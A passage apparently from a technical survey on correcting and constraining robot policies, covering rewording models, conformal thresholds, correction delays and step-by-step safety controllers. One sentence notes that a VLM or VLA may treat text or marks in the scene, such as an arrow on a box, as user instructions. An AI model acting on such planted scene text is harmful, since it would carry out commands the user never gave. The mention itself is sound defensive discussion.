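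The users supplied that memory, so the second result reflects more than better control of the arm. The study also didn't test people moving the arm with the keys alone. Chan and Kao expect that the drawer would then have closed harshly, which is plausible, but without that comparison the results don't show how much the policy contributed.

A model can make such corrections too. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) retrieves an earlier successful run and adjusts the policy's movements so that the distances between gripper and objects change as they did in that run. If no adjustment brings the movement closer to the earlier run, the system keeps the policy's original movement. But a VLM decides which object in the new scene corresponds to the old one, so a wrong choice would direct the arm to the wrong object.

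### Learning which rewordings help

Rewording the instruction is another way to correct a policy without retraining it. Jeong and colleagues trained a rewording model by trying out sentences on the robot.

1. A VLM describes videos of the robot step by step, for example "put the green block in the blue bin". The rewording model learns to produce such descriptions from the camera image and the user's request.
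2. A language model writes 16 variations of each sequence of sentences. The researchers run the VLA with each and measure whether it does better than with the original request.
3. The rewording model trains further on the sequences that helped most.
4. A separate network learns to predict, from the first camera image and the request, how much rewording will help.

If the predicted benefit is too small, the system leaves the instruction alone. The researchers set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to test cases in which rewording had done harm, so that at most about 10% of such cases would pass it.

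Without this calibration, the system reworded 38.9% of the simulated requests where rewording was harmful, and 61.1% of those on a real arm. Calibration cut these rates to 9.3% and 2.2%, but the system also reworded slightly fewer of the requests that would have benefited. Overall success in simulation rose modestly, from 70.9% when the system always reworded to 75.0% when it could decline and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold. As with KnowNo, the guarantee applies only to cases like those used for calibration.

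The rewording model processes the scene again during the task, so it can also respond to changes. In one run, a person took a green cube out of the basket after the robot had put it there. With the original instruction, the VLA put the cube in the wrong basket. The rewording model produced a new sentence for the cube, and the robot put it back correctly.

As with HAMSTER's paths, though, a reworded instruction is only a guess at which of two oranges the user meant. The network that decides whether to reword predicts task success, which helps only if the definition of success in the training data matches the user's.

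### Corrections that come too late

A correction only helps if the mistake can still be undone. In Chan and Kao's study, users could pick up dropped sponges and continue. In the drawer task, the policy alone sometimes jammed the drawer or pushed it out of its slot, and a trial ended when the robot reached a state it could not recover from.

Suppose a gripper moves towards a wine glass at 25 cm per second. The user takes one second to notice the danger and press a key. The robot then finishes up to eight planned actions, which takes up to 0.8 seconds at ten actions per second, before it computes new ones. The gripper can travel 25 × 1.8 = 45 cm before the correction has any effect, so it could hit a glass that was 30 cm away when the user began to react. A stop button that interrupts the planned actions immediately would stop the gripper after 25 cm.

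Asking beforehand makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo. A simple rule is that the robot should ask when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the time it would take to fix, is greater than the time the question takes. If a question takes the user five seconds and moving the apple to the other orange takes 30 seconds, the robot should ask when the probability of a mistake is above one in six. If the mistake would take an hour to clean up, the threshold falls to about one in 700.

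KnowNo doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In its error rate, putting an apple by the wrong orange counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A designer could calibrate separate thresholds for harmless and dangerous actions, but would first need to know which actions are dangerous.

### Goals and constraints

A robot can satisfy a goal such as "put the apple by the orange" at the end of the task, but it has to satisfy a constraint such as "never touch the glass" at every moment. If c(s) is the distance between the robot and the glass in state s, the constraint is c(sₜ) > 0 for all t, so a single touch violates it even if the robot later reaches the goal.

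None of the goal formats guarantees that the robot will keep out of a region. A photograph of the finished scene doesn't show the movement, and RT-Trajectory may deviate from its drawn path. A prohibition in words can fail completely. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), π0.5 received instructions of the form "do not" followed by a task, and completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, against a comparison rate of 86.7%. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the network's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present but had little effect on the movement.

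Enforcing a constraint takes a separate component that can overrule the policy. A motion planner can check a whole route against a geometric model of the scene before the arm moves, and look for another route if it finds a collision. A safety controller works step by step. It takes the policy's proposed action and finds the closest one that satisfies a rule such as

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ)

where h is the distance to the forbidden region and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the gripper is 4 cm from the region, γ is 0.25, and the policy wants to move 3 cm towards it and 2 cm up. The new distance must be at least 3 cm, so the controller allows 1 cm towards the region and the full 2 cm up. The next step can bring the gripper at most 0.75 cm closer, so it never arrives.

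This protects the glass even if the policy has misread its goal, but only if the model of the scene is right. The forbidden region has to be in the correct place, with a margin for camera errors, and the rule must cover the arm's elbow and whatever the gripper is holding. The arm must also be able to stop within the distance the rule allows. A step-by-step controller can leave the arm stuck in front of an obstacle that a planner would find a way around.

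Neither component has access to the user's intent. If the user asks for the wine glass, a rule against touching it makes the task impossible until someone decides that the rule no longer applies. The controller can't identify a valuable object unless a person or a model has marked it. It will also let the robot put the apple beside the wrong orange, as long as the robot hits nothing on the way.

A VLM or VLA may also mistake text or marks in the scene, such as an arrow printed on a box, for instructions from the user.

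### How quickly people give and correct goals

The user studies measure different parts of the process. Chan and Kao timed successful trials with corrections, but their users did not choose between formats. In Mehta and colleagues' study, people made drawings about twice as fast as physical demonstrations. *CLARA* (2026), a system that asks questions about vague requests, produced results closer to what its users intended, but the researchers had not yet tried it on real robots. None of these studies had the same people give the same goals as sentences, sketches, paths and points, so their times and success rates can't be used to rank the formats.

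A comparison of ways to give a robot its goal would have to include the time spent on corrections. Suppose a sentence takes three seconds to say and the robot misreads it 40% of the time. Suppose also that a sketch takes 15 seconds, as in the table-setting experiment of Sundaresan and colleagues, and that the robot misreads it 10% of the time. If one correction takes c seconds and always works, the average times are 3 + 0.4c for the sentence and 15 + 0.1c for the sketch. These are equal at c = 40, so the sentence is faster on average if a correction takes less than 40 seconds, and the sketch is faster if it takes longer.
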